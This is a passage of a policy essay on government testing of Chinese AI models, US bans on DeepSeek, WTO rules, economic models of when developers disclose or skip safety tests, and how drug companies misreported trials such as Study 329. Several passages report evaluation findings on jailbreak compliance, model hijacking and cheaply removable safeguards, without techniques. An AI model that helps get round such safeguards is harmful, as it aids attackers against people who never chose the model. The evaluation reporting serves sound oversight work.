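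CAISI tested Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the overall hacking score rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and that the simulated network has no active defenders. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to produce exploits, but it never produced one that let an attacker run any code they liked on the target. The strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Small differences between scores deserve little weight, however, since CAISI's two July reports give GLM-5.2 about 21% and 24% on the same benchmark.

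UK AISI's involvement helps somewhat, because it has more money and staff than CAISI and no duty to defend American companies. But Britain is a close American ally, Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and any mistake in a set-up that both testers share will affect both their results. Lutnick still presented the Kimi K3 result online as proof that America leads.

Separate British tests are a better check. UK AISI reports testing GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own hacking tasks and simulated networks. It concluded that the gap between open-weight and closed models had shrunk in 2026, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). Clark co-founded Anthropic, but here he mostly quotes the institute. The conclusion fits reasonably well with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 could hack about as well as Opus 4.6, an American model released only four months earlier.

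### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to new models before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. It bars agencies from requiring licences for AI products. It also sets up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and the NSA will use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

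A week later, on the day Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story and names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials. CAISI could keep testing models and sharing the results inside government.

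Secrecy can keep useful details from attackers and make American developers more willing to cooperate. Both are weak reasons for secrecy about open-weight Chinese models, because anyone can download and test them.

Members of both parties objected, mostly because of China. The Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the White House science office to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that open findings help American researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek lets businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August the Democratic representative Ro Khanna wrote to Lutnick to ask why CAISI had lost two leaders within months and why it no longer published results on Chinese censorship and propaganda, which Trump had told it to study in his own AI plan (House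 Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

By then, CAISI was publishing on Chinese models again. NIST's list of CAISI publications includes reports on Kimi K3 and two Z.ai models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, all from July 2026 or later. Khanna was right that the reports no longer included censorship results, but the June instruction cannot be the whole reason, because CAISI had already left them out of its DeepSeek V4 Pro report in May.

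The same list includes no stand-alone report on an American model from those months. The reports on Chinese models use American ones only as a baseline. Even if every published number were accurate, the public would still get a slanted picture, because it hears about a Chinese model's weaknesses in detail but learns of an American model's mainly when the developer chooses to describe them.

### What the American restrictions rest on

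Buyers can act on CAISI's findings without any law. Chinese models have accounted for more than 30% of American companies' use on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, in every week since early February 2026. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites this figure from CNBC. The legal restrictions have mostly covered government use, and CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on them.

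Congress passed the first major ban in December 2025, in the annual defence act. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that the Defense Department may not buy or use AI from DeepSeek or High Flyer, the investment firm behind it, or AI systems from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Another section requires intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems. Officials can grant waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. A developer cannot avoid the ban by getting better test results, because the ban depends on where a system comes from.

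The Department of Homeland Security then issued an exclusion and removal order against DeepSeek for civilian agencies. Such an order bars a technology supplier from government systems on the advice of a federal council on supply-chain security, and agencies must comply, according to CISA (2025), the department's cybersecurity agency. The order is dated 24 July 2026 but became public only in October. It requires agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them, along with other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology, unless they obtain an exception.

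Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the department's reasons, most of which concern data. DeepSeek's servers are in China, Chinese law gives the state wide access to private companies' systems, and prompts from federal employees could reveal sensitive information. The department adds that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" and cites a study of flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), a machine-written article and so only weak evidence, found neither of CAISI's DeepSeek evaluations in the order's footnotes. The department also reviewed unpublished evidence from the council, which may include test results.

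This reasoning applies much better to the app than to the weights. If a contractor downloads a DeepSeek model and runs it on an American server, no prompts go to China, and flaws in an iPhone app don't matter. The 2025 hijacking result would have been a far better argument against that contractor's product, because it came from downloaded weights. The department seems to have had this relevant evidence from another part of the government and not used it.

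At least one American ban cited safety findings. In February 2025, before CAISI had tested DeepSeek, the governor of Virginia barred it from state devices and networks. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* records that the governor's reasons included Chinese access to data, as well as studies of DeepSeek's vulnerability to jailbreaks and its failure to block harmful prompts.

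American officials have since discussed wider measures. In July 2026, the month Moonshot released Kimi K3, China's commerce ministry protested against an American plan to investigate and perhaps sanction Chinese AI companies. Part of the American case is about copying. In September, American security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of training their models on billions of tokens (small pieces of text) taken from American models.

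In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the CCP used a CAISI finding more directly. They warned that NIST had identified a Z.ai model as the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, and added that anyone could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The committees want the government to track where Chinese models are used and to penalize companies that copy American models.

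Lutnick had argued in 2025 that Chinese models were dangerous to rely on because they were weak, and a year later the committees argued that they were dangerous partly because they had become strong. Both arguments may be correct, since a model can be easy to hijack and also good at hacking. But a Chinese developer could reasonably conclude that any result will count against it. Z.ai published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, as CAISI noted in each part of its report. It may not have run the tests. If it did, good safety results would not have allowed the Pentagon to use its products, and a high hacking score would have given Congress another argument for restrictions.

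### China's reply and its own controls

China answered the Homeland Security order the day after it became public. In *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*, Chan (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposes "overstretching" the idea of national security and politicising trade and technology. The commerce ministry called the ban discriminatory and promised all necessary measures against actions that substantively harm China. Despite the article's title, DeepSeek did not immediately comment.

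A week earlier, Beijing had proposed its own limits on exports of certain advanced AI models. China therefore accepts that a government may control who gets a powerful model, but objects to how Washington uses that power. If both governments expand their policies, American rules will stop more buyers from using Chinese models, and Chinese rules will keep the best ones from being exported. CAISI would then have fewer new models to download.

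### What world trade rules require

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade sets a fairly demanding standard for safety-based barriers. It covers compulsory product rules and the tests used to enforce them. A country may not treat an imported product worse than a similar domestic one, or restrict trade more than it needs to for a legitimate aim such as safety or national security. When it judges the risk, it should consider the available scientific and technical information. It must also test foreign suppliers' products on terms no less favourable than those for domestic suppliers in a comparable situation.

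If the United States banned the sale of any downloadable model that answers more than half of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, the ban would cover R1-0528, which answered 94%. To defend the ban, American officials would have to hold gpt-oss to the same limit and test both models the same way, either with filters or without. China could argue that requiring sellers to add a filter would protect users just as well and restrict trade less. Most of the objections to CAISI's methods would become legal arguments. But a panel would first have to decide whether a downloaded model is a good, because the agreement does not cover services.

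The actual American measures mostly fall outside these rules. The agreement does not apply to specifications governments set for their own purchases. A separate agreement on government procurement binds only the countries that have joined it, and China, which applied in 2007, still has not. The US government can therefore bar DeepSeek from federal offices without showing the WTO any test results.

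A ban on private use would be easier to challenge, but the United States would probably rely on the security exception. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a country take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain situations, including an "emergency in international relations". American governments have long maintained that only the country invoking the exception can judge whether it applies. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia over goods in transit. It ruled that panels may check whether an emergency exists and whether the measure is plausibly connected to it, but it left each country wide freedom to define its own security interests.

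Under that approach, a panel might ask whether tension between the United States and China amounts to an emergency, and whether a ban on Chinese AI could plausibly relate to it. It would have little reason to ask whether the tests behind the ban were fair. Even a clear ruling against the ban might have no effect. In 2022 a panel rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear any case since December 2019, so the ruling never took effect. China could similarly win a case over its AI models and still have to choose between accepting the ban and retaliating.

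## When does it pay a developer to stay silent, or not to test at all?

A buyer who learns that Z.ai published no safety results for GLM-5.2 might suspect that the results were bad, but can't easily find out whether Z.ai ran the tests at all. Economists have modelled this problem since the early 1980s. Their models show when buyers' suspicion is enough to make companies disclose their results, and when a company does better by hiding a result or not testing.

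### How suspicion can force disclosure

Suppose many sellers offer products whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Every seller has tested its product and knows its quality. Buyers know only the range and pay a price equal to the average quality they expect. A seller may publish its result or keep quiet, but cannot publish a false one.

If all the sellers kept quiet, buyers would pay 50. A seller with a quality of 80 would then gain 30 by publishing, and every other seller above 50 would gain too. Once those sellers published, buyers would know that the silent ones lay between 0 and 50, and would pay them only 25. Sellers between 25 and 50 would then publish too, and the price for silent sellers would drop to 12.5. This would continue until only a seller with a quality of zero had no reason to publish. Economists call this process unravelling.

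The result goes back to *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981). In Milgrom's version, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. If reporting is free and the buyer can detect that something is missing, the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that the missing data are very bad. The salesman then does best by revealing everything. By this reasoning, a government would not need to require disclosure as long as it prohibited lying.

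### Two reasons silence survives

Publishing test results usually has a drawback, such as the fee for an outside audit or the useful information it gives competitors. In Ding's model of competing AI laboratories, for example, a rival may take a warning as a sign of progress and speed up its own research. Verrecchia (1983) studied how such drawbacks limit disclosure.

Suppose that publishing costs 10, and let x be the quality at which a seller earns the same whether it publishes or stays silent. If this seller publishes, it earns x − 10. If it stays silent, buyers pay it the average quality of all silent sellers, which is x/2 because their quality runs from 0 to x. Setting x − 10 equal to x/2 gives x = 20, so silent sellers earn 10. A seller with a quality of 30 publishes because that earns it 20, while a seller with a quality of 15 stays silent because publishing would earn it only 5. The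 threshold is always twice the cost in this example, so no seller has a reason to publish at a cost of 50 or more.

Ronald Dye (1985) examined a different problem, which is that buyers may not know whether a seller has tested. Take 200 sellers, of whom 100 have tested, and let publishing be free again. The 100 untested sellers have nothing to publish, and their average quality is 50. Tested sellers below some quality x keep quiet as well. Because quality is spread evenly, there are x of them, with an average of x/2. Buyers cannot tell the two groups apart, so they pay every silent seller the same price:

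(100 × 50 + x × x/2) / (100 + x)

A tested seller exactly at the threshold earns the same whether it discloses or hides its result, so this price must equal x. Multiplying out gives x² + 200x − 10,000 = 0, and x is about 41. Tested sellers below 41 hide their results.

If nine in ten sellers have tested, there are 900 tested sellers for every 100 untested ones, so the number who hide their results is 9x instead of x. The equation becomes 9x² + 200x − 10,000 = 0, and the threshold falls to about 24.

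| Share of sellers who have tested | Tested sellers hide any quality below | Share of silent sellers who are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 41 | 29% |
| Nine in ten | 24 | 68% |
| 99 in 100 | 9 | 90% |

Even when 99 in 100 sellers have tested, those with the worst results can stay silent and pass as untested. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) write in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that companies with bad results "ride on the coattails" of those that know nothing. As a result, untested sellers, whose products are worth 50 on average, get only 41 for them when half the market has tested.

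A seller that hasn't tested its product would like to prove that it has no test results to hide. Polinsky and Shavell assume that it can't, because no private auditor could certify that a company does not know something. They also assume that the state can sometimes find out what a company knows, since it can compel testimony and demand documents. They admit that the two assumptions are slightly in tension.

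### What a duty to disclose does to testing

So far we have assumed that the number of tested sellers is fixed. In practice, companies decide whether to test, and their decision depends on what they may do with the result.

Suppose again that half the sellers have tested and that disclosure is voluntary. An untested seller gets 41. If it tests and finds a quality below 41, it loses nothing, because it can stay silent and still get 41. If it finds a higher quality, which happens about 59% of the time, it publishes the result and gains 29 on average. The test is therefore worth about 17 to the seller.

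Now suppose that sellers must publish every result and that the government enforces this perfectly. Buyers can then be sure that a silent seller has not tested, so they pay it 50. A seller who tests receives a price equal to its true quality, which also averages 50. Since testing doesn't raise the average price, no seller would spend even 1 on it, and buyers would get no test results from a rule meant to inform them.

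Real companies have other reasons to test, and the effect is less drastic in Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, where a company that knows its product's risk can set a more profitable price. Testing therefore has some value even under a duty to disclose, but always less than under voluntary disclosure, so fewer companies test. Buyers learn about companies' bad results under a duty to disclose, while voluntary disclosure leads companies to test more and so to publish more good results. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society, and they could not find a simple condition that determines which effect is larger.

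Shavell's earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), was more favourable to a disclosure duty on sellers. It distinguished between information that is mere foreknowledge and information that can raise the value of what is sold, and concluded that voluntary disclosure gives too much incentive to acquire information. In the example above, a test worth 17 to a seller may only change the price that buyers pay, without improving any product, so the money spent on the test is wasted from society's point of view. The argument is weaker for a safety evaluation that lets buyers avoid a dangerous product or lets the maker repair it. Friehe and Schulte (2026) also compare mandatory and voluntary disclosure when companies choose whether to test, and Ding cites them for the point that mandatory rules may change which evaluations companies run.

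A government might instead leave some room for silence and fine companies it catches hiding results. Suppose that half the sellers have tested, and that a seller who hides a result faces an expected fine of 10. The threshold below which sellers hide results falls from 41 to about 32, but the value of a test also falls, from 17 to about 13. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) finds this trade-off in a more general model, where stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages the search for information.

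The effect of a penalty depends on who receives it. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studied sellers who must pay damages to buyers if caught hiding a result, and found that higher damages or a higher chance of being caught can lead to less disclosure. Disclosure also falls in the running example if sellers who hide a result expect to repay half of what their buyers overpaid. Buyers pay more for a silent seller's product because they may get some money back, so the threshold for hiding rises from 41 to about 45. A fine paid to the state does not have this effect, because buyers receive none of it.

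Liability for harm also affects a company's incentive to test. Under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers can then ignore the risk because they expect full compensation. Polinsky and Shavell find that a duty to disclose makes no difference in that case, and companies still have some reason to test because they need to know their own costs. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took too little care. Companies in the model take enough care to avoid paying, so buyers bear the remaining harm, and a duty to disclose discourages testing just as it does without liability.

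Governments could also order companies to test. Polinsky and Shavell argue that a government with perfect control over testing should require disclosure too, but they point out that real testing rules are narrow. US rules required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire resistance but not for poisonous smoke. A fixed list of tests for AI models would probably have the same weakness and go out of date sooner.

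Data on real companies give some reason for caution about these models. In 2019 the FDA ended a reporting exemption for some kinds of medical device and released 6 million adverse event reports that the public had not seen. Kao and Cunningham (2026), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, found that innovation in the affected markets then fell by 17%. They attribute most of the fall to what companies learned about competitors' products, and less to losing the ability to withhold information about their own. The study measured innovation, not safety testing, so this is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that disclosure can discourage investment even by companies with no bad results to withhold.

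### When it pays not to know

When a result is bad, the sellers above only miss out on a higher price. A developer whose finding could trigger an export control or a ban may lose a whole market, so it has a stronger motive to avoid testing.

Consider a developer that must disclose whatever it finds. It needs four numbers:

- q, the chance that the test gives a bad result
- B, the loss if it discloses that result and is shut out of the market
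- L, the expected later cost if the flaw exists and stays hidden for now
- t, the cost of the test

The developer expects to pay t + qB if it tests and qL if it doesn't, so testing is cheaper only when q(L − B) > t.

Suppose q is 0.2, B is 100, L is 60 and t is 2, with the losses in millions of dollars. Then q(L − B) is −8, which is less than t, so the developer does not test. Because −8 is also less than zero, the developer would not test even if the test were free.

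An L of 60 could be a 30% chance of losing 200, so a developer may decline to test even though a scandal would cost it twice as much as disclosure. A delay before the flaw surfaces also makes L look smaller to managers who care most about the next few years or expect to have left by then.

As long as B is larger than L, developers have the strongest reason to avoid the tests that are most likely to find a flaw. When the chance of a flaw (q) is 0.2, testing leaves the developer 10 worse off than not testing, and this gap grows to 22 when q is 0.5.

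Now suppose a developer with a bad result can repair the product and return to the market, at a cost of 20 in repairs and lost sales. Then 20 replaces B, q(L − B) becomes 8, and the developer tests.

| What the developer does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Does not test | 0.2 × 60 = 12 |
| Tests, and loses the market after a bad result | 2 + 0.2 × 100 = 22 |
| Tests, and can repair and return | 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 6 |

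Testing remains worthwhile as long as the route back costs less than 50. A government that kept the permanent ban and relied on punishing hidden flaws would have to raise L from 60 to more than 110, which is hard to do if most hidden flaws are never discovered. A safe harbour, a rule that waives or reduces the penalty for those who report a problem themselves, lowers B just as a route back does.

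The developer also has to believe that it will be allowed to return. If being kept out for good would cost it 100, it tests only if it puts the chance of returning above 62.5%. Fable 5 recently returned within three weeks, though officials set no criteria for reimposing the controls. Philips was still waiting nearly two years after its court order. Clear, published conditions for return might therefore encourage testing more than a lighter penalty that officials apply unpredictably.

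Making return too easy could weaken prevention, because the threat of losing a market is also a reason to build a safe product. In the example, halving the chance of a flaw from 0.2 to 0.1 saves 6 for a developer that never tests, but only 2 for one that tests and can return for 20, so the second developer will spend less on prevention. Users may still be better off with the second developer, because it finds and repairs its flaws, but a regulator who cares about prevention would not want the cost of return to fall close to zero.

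Buyers can also make testing worthwhile by paying more for a tested product. If a clean result brings in extra sales worth more than 12.5, the developer in the example tests, even though it would still lose the whole market after a bad result. A procurement rule that favours tested models could have this effect.

But such a reward can also encourage weak tests. Suppose a clean result is worth 20. A thorough test that always finds the flaw leaves the developer 6 better off than not testing. A light test that costs the same but misses half of all flaws leaves the developer 12 better off, because it produces more clean results and fewer disclosures. So a government or large customer that rewards clean results also needs to specify how thorough the test must be and have a way to check.

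### How far the models fit AI

Unravelling starts with the sellers with the best products, who must be able to prove their quality. For AI models, bad news is often much easier to prove than good news. Anyone with access can try to reproduce a reported jailbreak, as Anthropic did with Amazon's. It is harder to show that a model has no dangerous capability, because a tester with better elicitation might later find one.

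It is hard for a careful developer to stand out when buyers can't tell a thorough test from a light one. Suppose one model in five has a dangerous flaw. After a clean result from a light test that catches half of the flaws, the chance of a flaw is still 11%. After a clean result from a thorough test that catches 95% of them, it is about 1%. Buyers who see only that both results are clean will pay the same for either model, so the careful developer gets no return on the extra work. A trusted outside tester could help, mainly by vouching for how thorough the test was.

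Many buyers also cannot interpret a safety result, or do not notice that one is missing. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* shows that even a small share of buyers who assume every product is safe reduces the incentive to disclose. In the example with sellers whose quality ranges from 0 to 100, suppose every seller has tested and all buyers believe published results, but one buyer in ten assumes a silent seller's quality is 100. If the price is the average of what buyers would pay, sellers below about 18 stay silent. Without those buyers, nearly all of these sellers would publish.

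Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, likewise find that companies are less likely to disclose when more buyers are unaware that a problem is possible. In their model, a company discloses more if it can direct the information only to buyers who already know about the risk. AI developers can do something similar by briefing governments and large customers privately, but the public may then learn very little. However, Schmitt and Bruckner (2022), in *Unaware consumers and disclosure of deficiencies*, find that greater buyer awareness or expertise does not always increase disclosure, because the effect depends on how much competition there is.

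A more basic problem is that the buyer of an AI model often isn't the person it would harm. If criminals use a jailbroken model to attack a hospital, the victims include patients who never chose the model. A company that uses the same model to write software may not care much about the jailbreak, and may even prefer a model that refuses less. Suspicious buyers cannot force disclosure of a risk that doesn't affect what they would pay. This is a good reason for governments to get involved, but doing so by restricting market access raises B.

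Dye's assumption that outsiders do not know who has tested fits some developers better than others. The public knows that several large companies test their models for help with biological weapons. If one of them published nothing about biological risks for its next model, buyers could reasonably assume that it was withholding a bad result. A smaller or less open developer can more plausibly say that it did not run the tests.

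Staff also make results harder to hide, because a serious safety evaluation takes several people and any of them might talk to a regulator or a journalist. In the worked example, a developer that tests and hides a bad result expects to pay at least 14, with 2 for the test and 12 for the later cost of the flaw. It would pay more if a leak showed that it had known. Not testing costs 12, and there is no result to leak. So the fear of leaks, like a strictly enforced duty to disclose, discourages hiding but can push a developer towards not testing. The exception is when staff can also expose the decision not to test and a court or regulator would treat that decision as seriously as a hidden result.

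## What did drug companies do with trials that went badly?

Drug companies have less freedom than AI developers to avoid testing, because the FDA will not let them sell a new drug without trials. A company must register with the agency every trial it intends to use in its application, and state beforehand what it will measure and how it will analyse the results. It then hands over the results and the raw data, and FDA statisticians run their own checks. So a company can't easily hide a failed trial from the agency, or switch to a more favourable measure after seeing the results.

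For a long time, doctors saw much less of the trial evidence than regulators did. They relied mainly on medical journals, and companies and their researchers had a large say in which trials were written up and which results were stressed. Few doctors knew how many trials existed, so most had no reason to suspect that any were missing. A company could therefore give the regulator the full results while showing only selected ones to the doctors who prescribed its drug.

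### What the FDA saw and what doctors read

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared FDA reviews of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about the same trials. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 adult patients. The researchers noted whether the FDA considered each trial positive on the main outcome the company had set in advance. They then looked for an article about each trial and wrote to the company if they found none.

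| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive anyway | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The questionable trials include some that missed their main outcome but did well on several others. A doctor who read every article would have seen 48 of 51 trials, or 94%, reported as positive. The FDA judged 38 of 74, or 51%, to be positive. The 11 articles that contradicted the FDA presented some other result as if it had been the main one, and nine of them left out the original main outcome.

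The researchers also compared the drugs' effect sizes, meaning the difference between the drug and placebo groups divided by the spread of patients' scores. The overall effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. If scores follow a bell curve, the average patient on one of these drugs did better than about 62% of patients on placebo by the FDA's data, and 66% by the journals'. Each drug beat placebo when the researchers pooled its trials, but by less than the published results showed. The published effect size was 11% to 69% higher, depending on the drug.

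Unpublished trials seem to explain somewhat more of this gap than misleading articles do. In the FDA's data, leaving out the unpublished trials raised the effect size from 0.31 to 0.37. The way the articles reported the published trials raised it further, to 0.41.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had not submitted the missing articles or journals had rejected them. They also probably counted as unpublished a few trials that had appeared only in articles covering several trials. Neither point does much to excuse the 11 articles that presented a failed or doubtful trial as a success.

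### Study 329

The best documented case of a misreported trial is Study 329, which tested paroxetine, an antidepressant that SmithKline Beecham, later part of GSK, sold as Paxil. The company ran the trial between 1994 and 1998 on 275 adolescents with major depression at 12 centres in the United States and Canada. Doctors gave each patient paroxetine, the older drug imipramine or a placebo for eight weeks.

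The company's plan for the trial named two main outcomes and six secondary ones. The first main outcome was the fall in a depression score that runs from 0 to 52. The company had said in advance that a difference of 4 points would matter clinically, but patients on paroxetine improved by 10.7 points on average and those on placebo by 9.1. The second was the share of patients who responded to treatment, which was 67% on paroxetine and 55% on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the secondary outcomes showed a significant benefit either.

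The company knew this well before it published. According to CMAJ (2004), the Canadian Medical Association's journal, an internal document stated that paroxetine had done no better than placebo in Study 329 and worse than placebo in another trial. The document recommended publishing the "positive data" from Study 329 and said it would be "commercially unacceptable" to state that the drug had not been shown to work.

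A writer at a medical communications company then wrote every draft of an article from a summary of the drug company's report, according to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*. The 22 named authors deny that the article was ghostwritten. JAMA, a leading journal, rejected the paper, according to the blog of David Healy, a psychiatrist and long-standing critic of the study. The Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry published it in July 2001, with the conclusion that paroxetine was safe and effective for adolescents.

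Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, including Healy, went back to the original plan and data in *Restoring Study 329* (2015). They found that the article reported four outcomes that were not in the plan, and these were the only ones with significant results. According to the company's own report on the trial, the company chose the four about two months before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. The team repeatedly asked GSK for a document from the time confirming this, but did not get one.

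Each outcome added to a failed trial is another chance of a lucky result. By the usual standard, a useless drug has a 5% chance of differing significantly from placebo on any one measure. The company tested 28 measures in its report. If these had been independent, the chance of at least one significant difference would have been 1 − 0.95²⁸, or about 76%. Measures of depression overlap a good deal, so the real chance was lower, but it was still far above 5%.

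The article also made the drug look safer than the records did. The table shows three counts of the patients who had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, or injured themselves.

| Count | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Placebo (87 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 1 |
| Company's own report | 7 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 2 |

The article and the company's report labelled most of these events "emotional lability", a term few doctors would read as a suicide attempt. The article also put psychiatric problems in the same "nervous system" category as headaches and dizziness, which were common in every group of patients. That category had 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo. Without the headaches and dizziness, the figures are 61 and 15, which is about four times as many events on paroxetine as on placebo, rather than less than twice as many.

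The article listed only side effects that affected at least 5% of patients, a rule that can hide a problem split among several labels. Suppose 10 of the 93 patients on paroxetine became agitated, and staff recorded four cases as "agitation", three as "nervousness" and three as "anxiety". More than 10% of patients would have had the problem, but the article would list none of these cases because no label would reach 5%.

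Some side effects were already missing from the company's report. Le Noury and colleagues checked the original forms for 31 patients on paroxetine and found 159 adverse events, but the report listed only 136. Their counts involve judgement, and they admit that other reasonable choices would give different numbers. Some of them joined the project because they already doubted the article, but they published their data so that others could check it. Their conclusion that the drug did not work depends less on trusting them, because their results for the planned outcomes matched those in the company's report. GSK told them that the article reflected its authors' honestly held views and was not false or misleading.

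### Where the approval gate did not reach

The FDA approved paroxetine for adults but never for patients under 18. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other uses, so the company could earn money from adolescents by convincing doctors, rather than the FDA, that the drug worked for them. It sent copies of the article to doctors who prescribed the drug in this way. *UK psychiatrists question SSRI warnings for under-18s* (Meek, 2004) reports that companies in Britain did not have to disclose trial data for a use that they were not seeking a licence for. GSK had published one of the three trials that British regulators used to assess paroxetine in children.

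*Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* recounts that New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data. In 2012 the company agreed to plead guilty to federal charges and pay $3 billion over several drugs, according to the US Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*. One guilty plea concerned false and misleading labelling of Paxil for patients under 18. The government also alleged that GSK had helped prepare a misleading article and had withheld data from two other trials in which Paxil failed.

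In another guilty plea, GSK admitted that it had failed to give the FDA certain safety data about its diabetes drug Avandia between 2001 and 2007, including data from two studies it ran because European regulators were worried about the drug's effects on the heart. Avandia was already on sale by then, so the FDA depended much more on the company's willingness to report.

The 2001 article is still in print. After a lawyer sued over it, the journal attached a notice in September 2025 alerting readers to unspecified concerns (Retraction Watch, *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*, 2025). By then other papers had cited the article 451 times. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because the lawyer had not shown that a journal article counts as a consumer good (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*,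 2026). In April, the journal still had not finished its own review.

### Did public registration help?

The obvious remedy was a public list of trials like the FDA's. The US government opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. In 2004, a group of medical journal editors announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and the registration rate then rose by 73% within five months. In 2007, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act made registration compulsory for many trials and required sponsors to post summary results within a year of completion.

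In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the 2008 comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the drugs' 30 trials positive, almost exactly the same share as before, and journals published all 15. Of the other 15, seven were openly reported as failures. By a slightly revised count, the same was true of only 4 of 37 such trials of the older drugs, so honest reporting of failed trials rose from 11% to 47%.

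Another six of the failed trials never appeared in a journal, five of them trials of vilazodone. The remaining two appeared only in a joint article, whose authors pooled the data and handled dropouts by a different method to get a significant result. The researchers found no distortion for the two newest drugs. Overall, the journals inflated the effect size by 0.05, half as much as before, and the inflation disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

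With only four drugs, one company's habits can change the result a lot. The improvement is probably real, since studies of other kinds of drugs have found something similar, but the new rules may not be the only cause. Lawsuits and bad publicity, including the 2008 paper, had also made it riskier to hide an antidepressant trial.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Researchers reported a significant benefit on the main outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been on the public register before publication.

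Kaplan and Irvin think registration helped cause the fall, because researchers could no longer choose their best result and call it the main one. Their best evidence is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If researchers had been free to present those results as the main ones, nearly half of the later trials might have looked like successes too.

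A before-and-after comparison cannot prove this, because all the trials changed from unregistered to registered at the same point, and anything else that changed around 2000 could have had the same effect. Kaplan and Irvin rule out a few alternatives. For example, the later trials compared drugs with placebo about as often as the earlier ones. Harder goals in the later trials are another possible cause, but a rough sorting of the trials Kaplan and Irvin list suggests that this explains little. Many early successes were on measures such as weight, blood pressure or artery width, while the later trials mostly counted events such as deaths and heart attacks. Yet among trials that counted deaths or serious illness, about 7 of 14 found a benefit before 2000, and 1 of 21 afterwards.

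A more serious reason for doubt is that 18 of the 25 later trials began before ClinicalTrials.gov existed, according to the start years Kaplan and Irvin give. Researchers must have registered these trials partway through or near the end, so registration could not have fixed the main outcome at the start. It may still have stopped researchers from changing the outcome later, but some of the fall probably has other causes, such as a shortage of good new heart drugs or better ordinary care for patients on placebo. The trials were also publicly funded, although companies often contributed money or drugs, so they are only indirect evidence about what companies do with their own trials.

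### A duty that few enforced

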